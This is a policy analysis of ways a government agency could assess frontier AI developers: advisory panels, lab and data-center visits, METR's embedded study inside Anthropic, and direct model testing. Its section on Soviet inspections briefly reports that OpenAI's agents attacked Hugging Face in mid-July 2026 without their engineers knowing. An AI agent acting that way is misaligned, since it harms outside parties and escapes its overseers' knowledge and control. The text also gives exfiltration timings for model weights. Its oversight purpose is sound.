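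Supporters of an exemption can argue that it would let experts speak more candidly and let agencies convene them faster. A company researcher is unlikely to describe an unreleased model's hacking ability in front of her competitors and the press. An academic might hesitate to say publicly that a company's tests are poor if she depends on that company for access to its models. Chartering a committee and finding a balanced group of members can take months, and the House sponsors wanted the NSA's first report within 90 days.

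The act already lets agencies close meetings to protect classified information or trade secrets, so the argument from secrecy is weaker than it looks. An agency that closes a meeting must still announce it and justify closing it, and the public can find out who sits on the committee.

An exemption would remove those checks along with the requirement for balance. The NSA could then fill a panel with employees of the companies it was assessing, or with people who already shared its view, and outsiders might never know. This would reduce accuracy as well as fairness, because members with the same employer or outlook tend to make the same errors. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from scoring the panel's forecasts, so a panel with a poor record could keep its influence for years.

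The act applies to groups that give collective advice. Under the government's regulations, it generally does not cover meetings where officials ask each person for an individual opinion. A consensus panel would therefore need the exemption more than a structured elicitation in which experts give separate probabilities, although combining those probabilities into a single figure could resemble group advice.

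Section 6601 contains no exemption from the act, so the NSA will ordinarily have to comply if it now wants collective advice from outsiders. It could still protect candor by keeping secret who gave which answer, while publishing the members' affiliations, the questions and the medians once the dates have passed. FRI does something similar with LEAP, publishing the medians and quoting members' reasons without naming them.

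## Visiting laboratories and data centers

The House bill's fourth method was to visit facilities where companies develop AI, which include both offices and data centers. Researchers plan models, run tests and discuss the results in the offices. The data centers, which can be thousands of miles away, hold the chips that train and run the models. An official who visits an office meets people and can watch them use the company's internal systems. At a data center she mostly sees machinery, and the few people there may never have used the newest model.

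An official assessing Anthropic may also need invitations from two companies. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the chips at its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The official would have to ask SpaceXAI, a competitor of Anthropic, to see those chips.

### What a visitor can check

| Question | At an office | At a data center |
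|---|---|---|
| How much computation is available? | Schedules and bills showing who used which chips | Power supply, cooling, type and number of chips |
| Which models exist? | Internal lists of models and training runs | Almost nothing |
| What can the newest model do? | Test records, or a demonstration | Nothing |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Who can copy them, and who approves it | Guards, locks, outgoing cables, disposal of old drives |

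Visitors cannot see the model itself at either a laboratory or a data center. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model to hack at an expert level or running one that answers questions about recipes.

At an office, the hosts can demonstrate the model, but they will usually choose the task. If the visitor brings her own task and the model succeeds, she has run a small direct test and can conclude that the model can do it. She can learn little from a failure, because nobody will have put much work into elicitation during a tour.

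The list of training runs is probably the most useful thing to ask for at an office. A visitor could pick an unfamiliar name, ask what it is and watch an engineer open its records. A company could prepare a misleading slide show in an afternoon, but forging months of consistent records at short notice would be much harder.

### From power to training computation

Agencies can calculate how much training a data center could support. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at SpaceXAI's second Memphis site had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts (MW) in the summer of 2026. The estimate was the same in November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed only one larger site, at 1,037 MW.

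Epoch AI, a research group, gets such figures mostly without entering the buildings. Computing equipment turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building roughly indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts identify the type of cooling on satellite images, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, the estimate almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. About 80% of the time, an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true power, which for Colossus 2 would mean between about 680 and 1,320 MW.

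The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX gave chip counts in a filing to investors. Epoch AI cites two clusters of about 110,000 chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000, for a total of at least 440,000. Cleanview, a commercial data provider, puts the total at roughly 550,000. A visitor could help settle which estimate is right by counting racks. If all the chips are in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, 440,000 chips would fill about 6,100 racks and 550,000 about 7,600.

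To estimate the computation available for training, an analyst divides the site's power by the power per chip to get the number of chips, then multiplies that number by each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the time in seconds. The table shows this calculation first with round numbers, then with figures derived from Epoch AI's estimates for the site.

| | Round numbers | From Epoch AI's estimates |
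|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.8 kilowatts | 2.15 kilowatts |
| Number of chips | 526,000 | 440,000 |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of peak speed achieved (assumed) | 35% | 35% |
| Length of training (assumed) | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total operations | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |

The 1.8 kilowatts is close to what each chip's share of a server uses, but the 946 MW also covers other computing equipment, which adds about 14%. The two speeds differ because chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so the second column is probably more accurate.

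The last two inputs are guesses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and outsiders rarely know how much. At 20% of peak speed the second total would be 3.4 × 10²⁷, and at 50% it would be 8.6 × 10²⁷. A run twice as long would double the total. The presidential order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and all of these totals are at least 30 times that threshold.

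### Why computation is a poor guide to capability

An agency would badly overestimate the size of a training run if it assumed that one company was using the whole site. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* adds a fourth, the start-up Reflection AI, which signed an agreement in June 2026. Some chips will also be serving customers instead of training models. A developer with a quarter of the chips for 90 days could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, compared with 6 × 10²⁷ for the whole site. It might also have chips elsewhere, so the total for one building does not limit what it can train. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each user has, since these deals are often secret. An official could ask to see the contracts, which would be more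 informative than inspecting the cooling fans again.

Even if the agency knew the exact amount of computation, it wouldn't know how capable the resulting model was. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times. After a year, 6 × 10²⁷ operations could therefore achieve what would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁸ at the low estimate or 3.6 × 10²⁹ at the high one. These figures differ by a factor of 20, which is far more than the uncertainty about the hardware.

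More computation doesn't always mean a better model, either. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out several months earlier. An agency that ranked the two models by training computation would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker, but it was generally stronger.

Computation is more useful for ruling things out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Under the same assumptions, Huawei would need about three and a half years at that site to match 90 days at Colossus 2. An agency could reasonably conclude that Huawei will not soon complete a run of that size there, but Huawei could still get a similarly capable model by using more efficient methods, renting chips elsewhere or distilling someone else's model.

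By watching construction, the agency could also learn months ahead that a site will gain computing capacity, though not what anyone will train with it. For example, Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1,530 MW in early 2027, when its third building is due. The agency would have to keep checking, because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

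Satellite images can help outsiders catch exaggerated claims about a data center's physical capacity, but not about what a model can do. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt when a satellite image showed only about 350 MW of cooling.

### The visits to Soviet laboratories

Weapons inspectors have had a similar problem, since many machines that make biological weapons can also make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. Leitenberg (1996) explains in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that most of the Soviet institutes that violated it were founded after the ban. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with about 25,000 employees that also made ordinary medical products.

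In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. The American and British governments formally protested in May 1990, and Biopreparat helped write the Soviet reply. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland, a deputy foreign minister told Kanatjan Alibekov, the Biopreparat official who delivered the text, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The American and British leaders also pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that the program existed.

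British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in 1991. They saw equipment on a scale that was hard to explain by medicine alone. The institute at Obolensk, for example, had dozens of fermentation tanks two stories tall. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described sealed chambers for testing how microbes spread through the air. He said the hosts used quarantine as a pretext to keep the visitors out of parts of Obolensk. At another institute, in Koltsovo, a technician said the staff were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted him.

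The team concluded that the program was illegal, but the hosts kept insisting that the work was peaceful. The hosts had had more than a year to prepare. Leitenberg reports that after Pasechnik's defection, Biopreparat removed special equipment from its mothballed production lines and allegedly destroyed documents.

The Russian government confirmed the violation only in January 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention. Leitenberg gives Pasechnik most of the credit for this admission. Another defector then reported that offensive work had continued even after Yeltsin banned it.

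In September 1992 Russia agreed to much better terms. Visitors could go to any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, talk to staff and make recordings (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Inspectors returned in 1993 and 1994 and found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", according to a press report quoted by Leitenberg. But Russia had not opened its military sites by May 1996. The number of visits is also unclear. One British minister told Parliament that experts had seen five sites since the agreement (Hansard, 1994), while another put the number at four (Hansard, 1999).

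Leitenberg also quotes a newspaper report that secret work continued in parts of the sites that the visitors never saw. The report relies on one defector's account, but if true, it would explain how a site could pass as a vaccine factory.

Inspectors who already believe a factory makes weapons can also mistake its ordinary dual-use equipment for evidence. When Russian inspectors visited the American drug company Pfizer under the same agreement, Radio Moscow announced that Pfizer was producing biological weapons.

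The visits gave good grounds for suspicion, but the visitors needed insiders to explain what they had seen. An agency assessing an AI company should therefore interview staff before visiting, so that it knows which room or record to ask for.

### Where the comparison fails

Software leaves far fewer physical traces than germs do. Inspectors can swab a wall for microbes, and a company can't quickly hide a two-story tank. But an engineer can copy a model to another site or delete it within minutes of the inspectors' arrival. Computers log these actions, but the company controls the logs.

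The Soviet hosts were also concealing a treaty violation, whereas American developers are domestic companies and can legally train a model that is very good at hacking. OpenAI announced that it had trained one. AI researchers can meet officials without defecting, although confidentiality agreements may limit what they say. An agency should therefore find a locked door at OpenAI much less suspicious than one at Obolensk, because the company may only be protecting trade secrets.

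Unlike the Soviet officials, who knew what they were hiding, OpenAI's engineers did not know in mid-July 2026 that their agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and a tour of the building would not have revealed it.

### What visits establish about theft

Visits are much better suited to the bill's main purpose, protection against theft. A model's security against theft depends on buildings, networks and people's habits, all of which an inspector can examine directly. She can watch whether guards check badges, ask how many employees can copy the weights, and have an engineer who isn't authorized to access them try to open them. NSA staff should be unusually good at this because they know how foreign intelligence services break in.

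Some of these checks support precise conclusions. A thief could send a one-terabyte model out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company has installed equipment that limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, and someone would have a decent chance of noticing. An inspector who confirms that the limit works, and that no other cable leaves the building, can conclude that stealing the model over that connection would take at least that long.

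At a shared site, she would also want to know how the owner keeps its customers' systems separate. Anthropic uses chips at Colossus 2 that belong to SpaceXAI, which trains competing models. A visit could also reveal ways to sabotage the site. Epoch AI notes that Colossus 2's gas turbines are across the state line in Mississippi, and Cleanview said in 2026 that the site had no power from the public grid. An attacker who disabled the turbines might therefore shut down much of the site without going near the chips.

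But an inspector sees only the protections in place that day. She can't tell from a tour whether a spy copied the model's weights last month or recruited an employee. Remote attackers don't enter the building, so the agency would also need network records and permission to try to hack into the facility's systems.

### Announced, unannounced and resident inspection

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defense contracting, and finds that companies often fall short of the rules when nobody checks. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity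 besides a password. Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment and discovered widespread violations once they began auditing.

Announced visits are the easiest to arrange. The right people and documents will be there, and Mitch and colleagues found that inspectors often help companies fix problems as well as find them. But the hosts can tidy up beforehand and choose the route. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, criticized proposals for investigating biological weapons that would have left the investigated country in control of the site. A developer that plans every stop on a tour has similar control. Two weeks' notice matters less for things that are hard to change, such as the number of chips or the layout of a network.

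Unannounced visits are better than announced ones for catching poor security habits. If a company leaves a server room unguarded for 30 days in a year, four visits on random days have about a 29% chance of catching it, and twelve have about a 64% chance. Unannounced visits are less useful for inspecting models, because staff can move a file before an inspector reaches the right desk. The NSA also has no legal right of entry, so companies would have to agree in advance to allow unannounced visits.

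Regulators with many sites can't inspect them all often. The rules on health records apply to more than a million organizations, and the office that enforces them was at one point down to 60 investigators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks plants to report their performance and any security problems, then concentrates its inspections on plants whose problems are serious or recurring. An agency overseeing frontier AI would have only a handful of developers to inspect, so it could visit each one often.

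Frequent inspections don't help if inspectors use bad tools or old standards. According to Mitch and colleagues, scanners that check companies handling payment cards sometimes missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses were certified anyway. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. In AI, such guidance could be out of date within months. The study also found too little public data to determine which regime produces the best security.

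Resident inspectors work at a site permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's do at American nuclear power plants. A resident at an AI developer would see ordinary working days, hear about incidents when they happened and know which changes were unusual. She would be much more likely than a visitor to notice a new model on the internal list. But she might grow too friendly with the developer's staff, which is a reason to rotate inspectors, and foreign spies would have another person to recruit. A resident with access to staff and internal data would also do much more than inspect a building. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were closer to this kind of residency than to a visit.

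## METR's eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They read internal documents, interviewed researchers and dealt with Anthropic's staff week after week, so they combined most of the House bill's methods. They also received a large amount of internal data. METR's findings, published on 5 November, are probably the best public evidence of what these methods can achieve when a developer cooperates.

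METR is a nonprofit, not a government agency, and had no power to demand access. KSL reports that Anthropic invited it in. In a statement published in full by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says Anthropic started the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

Donors fund METR. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for assessing risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units of text companies use to measure model usage. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it would lose a useful resource if a company stopped cooperating.

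### What METR could see

METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to its account of its access, which Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi. METR and Anthropic agreed in advance on a wide range of topics, which excluded particularly sensitive subjects. The table pairs the main kinds of internal data with the questions they could help answer.

| What Anthropic provided | What it could help to show |
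|---|---|
| Test scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks | Whether the newest models continue the public trend |
| Computation used for training | Whether bigger training runs explain the speedup |
| Past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, chips and data | Whether better methods explain it |
| Staff numbers, and who contributed to which advances | Whether hiring explains it |
| Spending on AI agents, amounts of code, surveys by team | How heavily staff rely on AI |
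| Documents on research that AI did by itself | Whether AI can do without a human partner |
| Forecasts of a future model's results | What Anthropic expects next |

An analyst who saw only the test scores might notice that Anthropic's models were improving faster, but could not tell whether the cause was AI, more researchers or more chips. The other rows let METR compare these explanations.

METR seems to have relied on Anthropic's tests of the unreleased models, since its summary mentions scores for them but doesn't mention METR running the models itself. It also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows more about measuring this acceleration. It had good reason to accept their help, but if the two researchers had misunderstood one of their own datasets, METR could easily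 have repeated the mistake. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

At the end of the assessment, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether METR's findings depended on it.

### How the index measures progress

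METR's main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires linking easy tests to hard ones.

An index of this kind gives each model a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, chosen so that together they predict the actual scores as well as possible. A common formula is

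score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s determines how sharply scores rise with capability.

In an invented example, s is 0.1, an easy test has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 155 should score about 92% and 62%. The same 15-point improvement in capability adds 19 percentage points on the easy test and 35 on the hard one, so raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress. If enough models take both tests, the index can also compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard one.

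The analyst then plots each model's score against its date and measures the slope. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum commentary on METR's chart, dprkay (2026) puts the recent slope at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. If the old trend was roughly a straight line, a year of recent progress equals almost two years at the old pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year matched that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

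METR's own range is wider than the statistical interval. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The interval mostly reflects how closely the models' scores follow the two trend lines, and it can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

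METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason. A benchmark needs answers that can be scored consistently, so it can test whether a model fixes a program but not, say, whether it chooses a research question worth a year of work. Developers also find it easiest to train models on tasks with checkable answers, because a computer can reward each correct one. METR accepts that the index may overstate progress by concentrating on such tasks, but notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

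For the NSA, this limitation would be worse in some fields than in others. Breaking into a network is a fairly well-specified task, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but persuading a population is not. But the index averages over many abilities, so an official who fully accepted METR's figure would know that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but not whether the latest one could break into a defended network.

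### What outsiders could have worked out

Outsiders did not have the scores of Anthropic's three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Those scores raised the estimated speedup from 1.7, the figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card, to 1.9. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report.

Not all of the unreleased models were far ahead, though. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models and beat them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. At the recent pace, that is about three weeks of progress.

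The chart is also consistent with more than one explanation. dprkay matches it fairly well by assuming that Anthropic's models jumped ahead with Mythos, its largest model family, and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. Over the next year, the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 would amount to about three months of progress at the old pace, which is small enough that an agency could probably plan for either rate.

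Outsiders had even less evidence about the cause. They could not see how much computation Anthropic used for training, how many people worked on each advance, or whether the company was running short of data or chips for experiments. METR could, but its view of the bottlenecks kept changing as it received more detailed information. An agency that left after two weeks might have reached a conclusion that METR later abandoned.

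On 20 November, METR followed up with tests of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence from these tests about how much AI could be speeding up research. Such tests are a useful check because they don't depend on a developer's own figures, but they can't include a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. According to the paper's full title, the relevant capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

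### How much of the speedup came from AI

According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and the 80% is a share of the added 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes probably mattered much more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

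AI's share of the speedup is harder to establish than the speedup itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI. METR had to look for other explanations and check whether the data supported them. It was confident in rejecting one, faster growth in training computation. In interviews, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

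The best rival explanation is that Anthropic may have benefited from a new training method a year later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that now covers METR's study, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, since they weren't good enough yet. Public scores show a similar change in Anthropic's models in late 2025.

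This explanation fits the start of the acceleration rather well, and METR's account leaves room for it. The disagreement is about why the pace is still high. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on this kind of training, which should help to separate the effect of a new training method from that of researchers' everyday use of AI. But according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI, so an outsider who finds nostalgebraist's argument convincing can't read METR's answer to it.

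The answer matters for the twofold threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. In the July 2026 version, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the doubling must be plausibly due to AI automating research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

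METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, though treating its confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. The increase due to AI alone is probably smaller. But Anthropic's threshold requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, which someone could accept even if other causes contributed a little. An official would be justified in believing that Anthropic was at or near its threshold, and should probably prepare as though Anthropic had crossed it.

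### Twelve times as productive

The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The answers came partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

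The staff's figure of 12 times is an estimate of AI's effect on their own work, whereas the index's figure of 1.9 times measures how quickly the company's models improve. The gap between the two therefore doesn't show that the staff exaggerated.

Suppose programming is half of a researcher's work, and AI makes it 12 times faster but leaves the other half unchanged. Work that used to take her 100 hours now takes about 54, so she works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. She could truthfully report a twelvefold gain in programming, and might carelessly give the same figure for her whole job.

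Even a researcher who really does everything 12 times faster may have to wait for computers. If she designs 12 experiments a day and has the chips to run two, her company will not learn 12 times as much. Cotra uses this to argue that a doubling of the company's progress requires a much larger gain for its researchers. She reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through bigger training runs and through better methods. If both used to contribute equally, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, because AI may not have caused the whole speedup.
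2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which use computation. In a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, where the two are equally important, the gain in researchers' work has to be the square of the gain in methods. That makes it between four and nine times.
3. Researchers have by now used up the easier ideas more quickly, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

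This is close to the 12 times staff reported, but the agreement depends a good deal on the assumption in the second step. If researchers' work has a weight of 70% and computation 30%, the required gain falls to between 2.7 and 4.8 times. Reversing the weights raises it to between 10 and 39 times. Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Her argument shows the two reports can be consistent, but it isn't strong evidence that the staff were right.

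Her definition of a tenfold gain is also very demanding, since it requires researchers to do ten days of every kind of work, including thinking and reading, in one day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had used much the same definition to examine an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. For that claim to hold, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who somehow worked four hours in every one. The writer thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful. Probably few employees had such a definition in mind when they answered a poll on Slack.

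People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes an experiment in which METR had 16 experienced programmers do real tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than Anthropic's current ones, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The misjudgment is more likely to still apply, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

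Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two measures can differ because someone who writes three reports in the time she used to write one may be producing two that her employer doesn't need. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report had already criticized the company's staff survey on similar grounds. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

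Counting output doesn't rely on memory, but it has other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated what the figure would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025. In all of his economic models, coding agents alone more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

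Overall, METR thought the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with several other figures. An agency could learn more from such polls by tracking how the answers change. If the same people exaggerate by the same amount each time, a rise from six to 12 still suggests that the new model helps them more, even if both numbers are far too high. The agency would have to ask the same employees the same question each time, which informal polls don't guarantee.

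### Redactions and disagreement

The most serious objection to the study is that the public can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that its report is therefore not transparent about the evidence, and that readers must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

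In its defense, METR says that it remained free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and that it was open about the gaps. The report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least tell which conclusions rest on published scores and which require trusting METR. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

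McCandlish argues that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which match his. He also defends the redactions because helping rivals go faster would add to the risks that worry METR, although Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and suggests that it subpoena Anthropic if necessary.

METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so the redactions give readers little reason to move far from 1.9. If Anthropic removed whatever would help rivals most, the redacted pages may describe the largest gains, and the true case for acceleration may be stronger than the public one. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying something like this.

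A second worry is that nearly all of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. There is no sign that anyone forged data, but METR could notice an omission only if another document or an interviewee revealed it.

Anthropic's motives are also hard to read. It was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. But during METR's assessment, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, so evidence that his own company was accelerating was awkward for him. METR's willingness to criticize its host counts in its favor. It published its doubts about Anthropic's August risk report on the same day.

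Before the study, METR had reasons to find a large acceleration surprising. Each new advance tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress had depended on growing amounts of computation, so doubling the pace would have required something else to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the evidence, most of the METR staff who worked on the project accepted that the pace had doubled, but METR reports that considerable uncertainty and disagreement remained.

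This disagreement should make an official less confident in the exact figure. It also makes the report more credible than a unanimous one might have been, since specialists ought to disagree about ambiguous evidence. An agency commissioning a similar study could ask each assessor for a separate estimate, as in structured elicitation, to see whether the dissenters thought the speedup was 1.6 or doubted there was any speedup.

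### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's access was for a single study, which ended on 29 October. Anthropic has also promised, without waiting for anyone else, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access. Amodei proposed them in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match Anthropic's commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

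McCandlish distinguished this commitment from METR's study, which he says began well before it. He said the study illustrates why evaluators are a good idea, because reviewers with more access get a clearer picture and can better draw attention to situations like this one. But he did not say in his November statement what the embedded evaluators can see, how long they will stay or what they can publish. Until both companies' terms are clear, an agency can't learn much about access at OpenAI from a promise to match Anthropic's commitment.

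Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, so a yearly eleven-week study like METR's would miss most of the models while they were new. An embedded evaluator with continuing access could see each model's scores as they came in and ask about a sudden change while people still remembered its cause.

METR could not publish non-public information without Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic could withhold whatever it considered too sensitive. Embedded evaluators working under the same rules may be the first outsiders to learn that a new model is dangerous but be unable to tell the public how they know. An agreement that lets them brief a government agency in confidence would largely get around this, provided the company can't edit the briefing. It would also help if they could choose whom to interview and run unreleased models themselves, instead of waiting for the company's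 scores.

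## How direct testing of models compares

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic but seems to have relied on the company for the unreleased models' scores. An assessor who runs a model herself doesn't need anyone else's account of what it did, although she still has to trust the developer to provide the right model. The 2025 bills left direct testing optional, but in June 2026 President Trump put it near the center of federal policy on frontier AI.

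### How a government test runs

The tester first needs access to the model. An ordinary account has the usual customer safeguards, so government testers sometimes ask the developer for a version with reduced safeguards. If that version stays on the developer's servers, the developer's engineers may be able to read the test questions, so an agency with secret questions would prefer to run the model on its own classified computers.

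The next step is elicitation, in which the tester rewrites her prompts, gives the model tools such as a programming environment, and lets it work for longer or try again. With enough access, she can also train it further on similar tasks. Repeated attempts alone can change the result. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain software flaw on each independent attempt, it will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. An attacker who can retry without being noticed could make 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 99%.

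The tasks can be exam questions, programming problems or whole simulated operations. DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, is the first benchmark from a partnership between CAISSI and Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well by remembering the answers.

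A computer can score some tasks, for example by checking whether the model obtained a hidden password. Experts have to grade others. Either way, the number of attempts matters, especially when the model fails. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If it fails all of 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%.

Finally, the tester needs a comparison with people. For weapons, the important quantity is often "uplift", meaning how much better someone does with the model than without it. In a hypothetical trial, 18 of 40 novices complete a laboratory exercise with AI, and 10 of another 40 complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% interval runs from about zero to 40. An agency might need hundreds of volunteers to get a precise estimate. The methods are also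 unsettled. In November 2026, CAISSI published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

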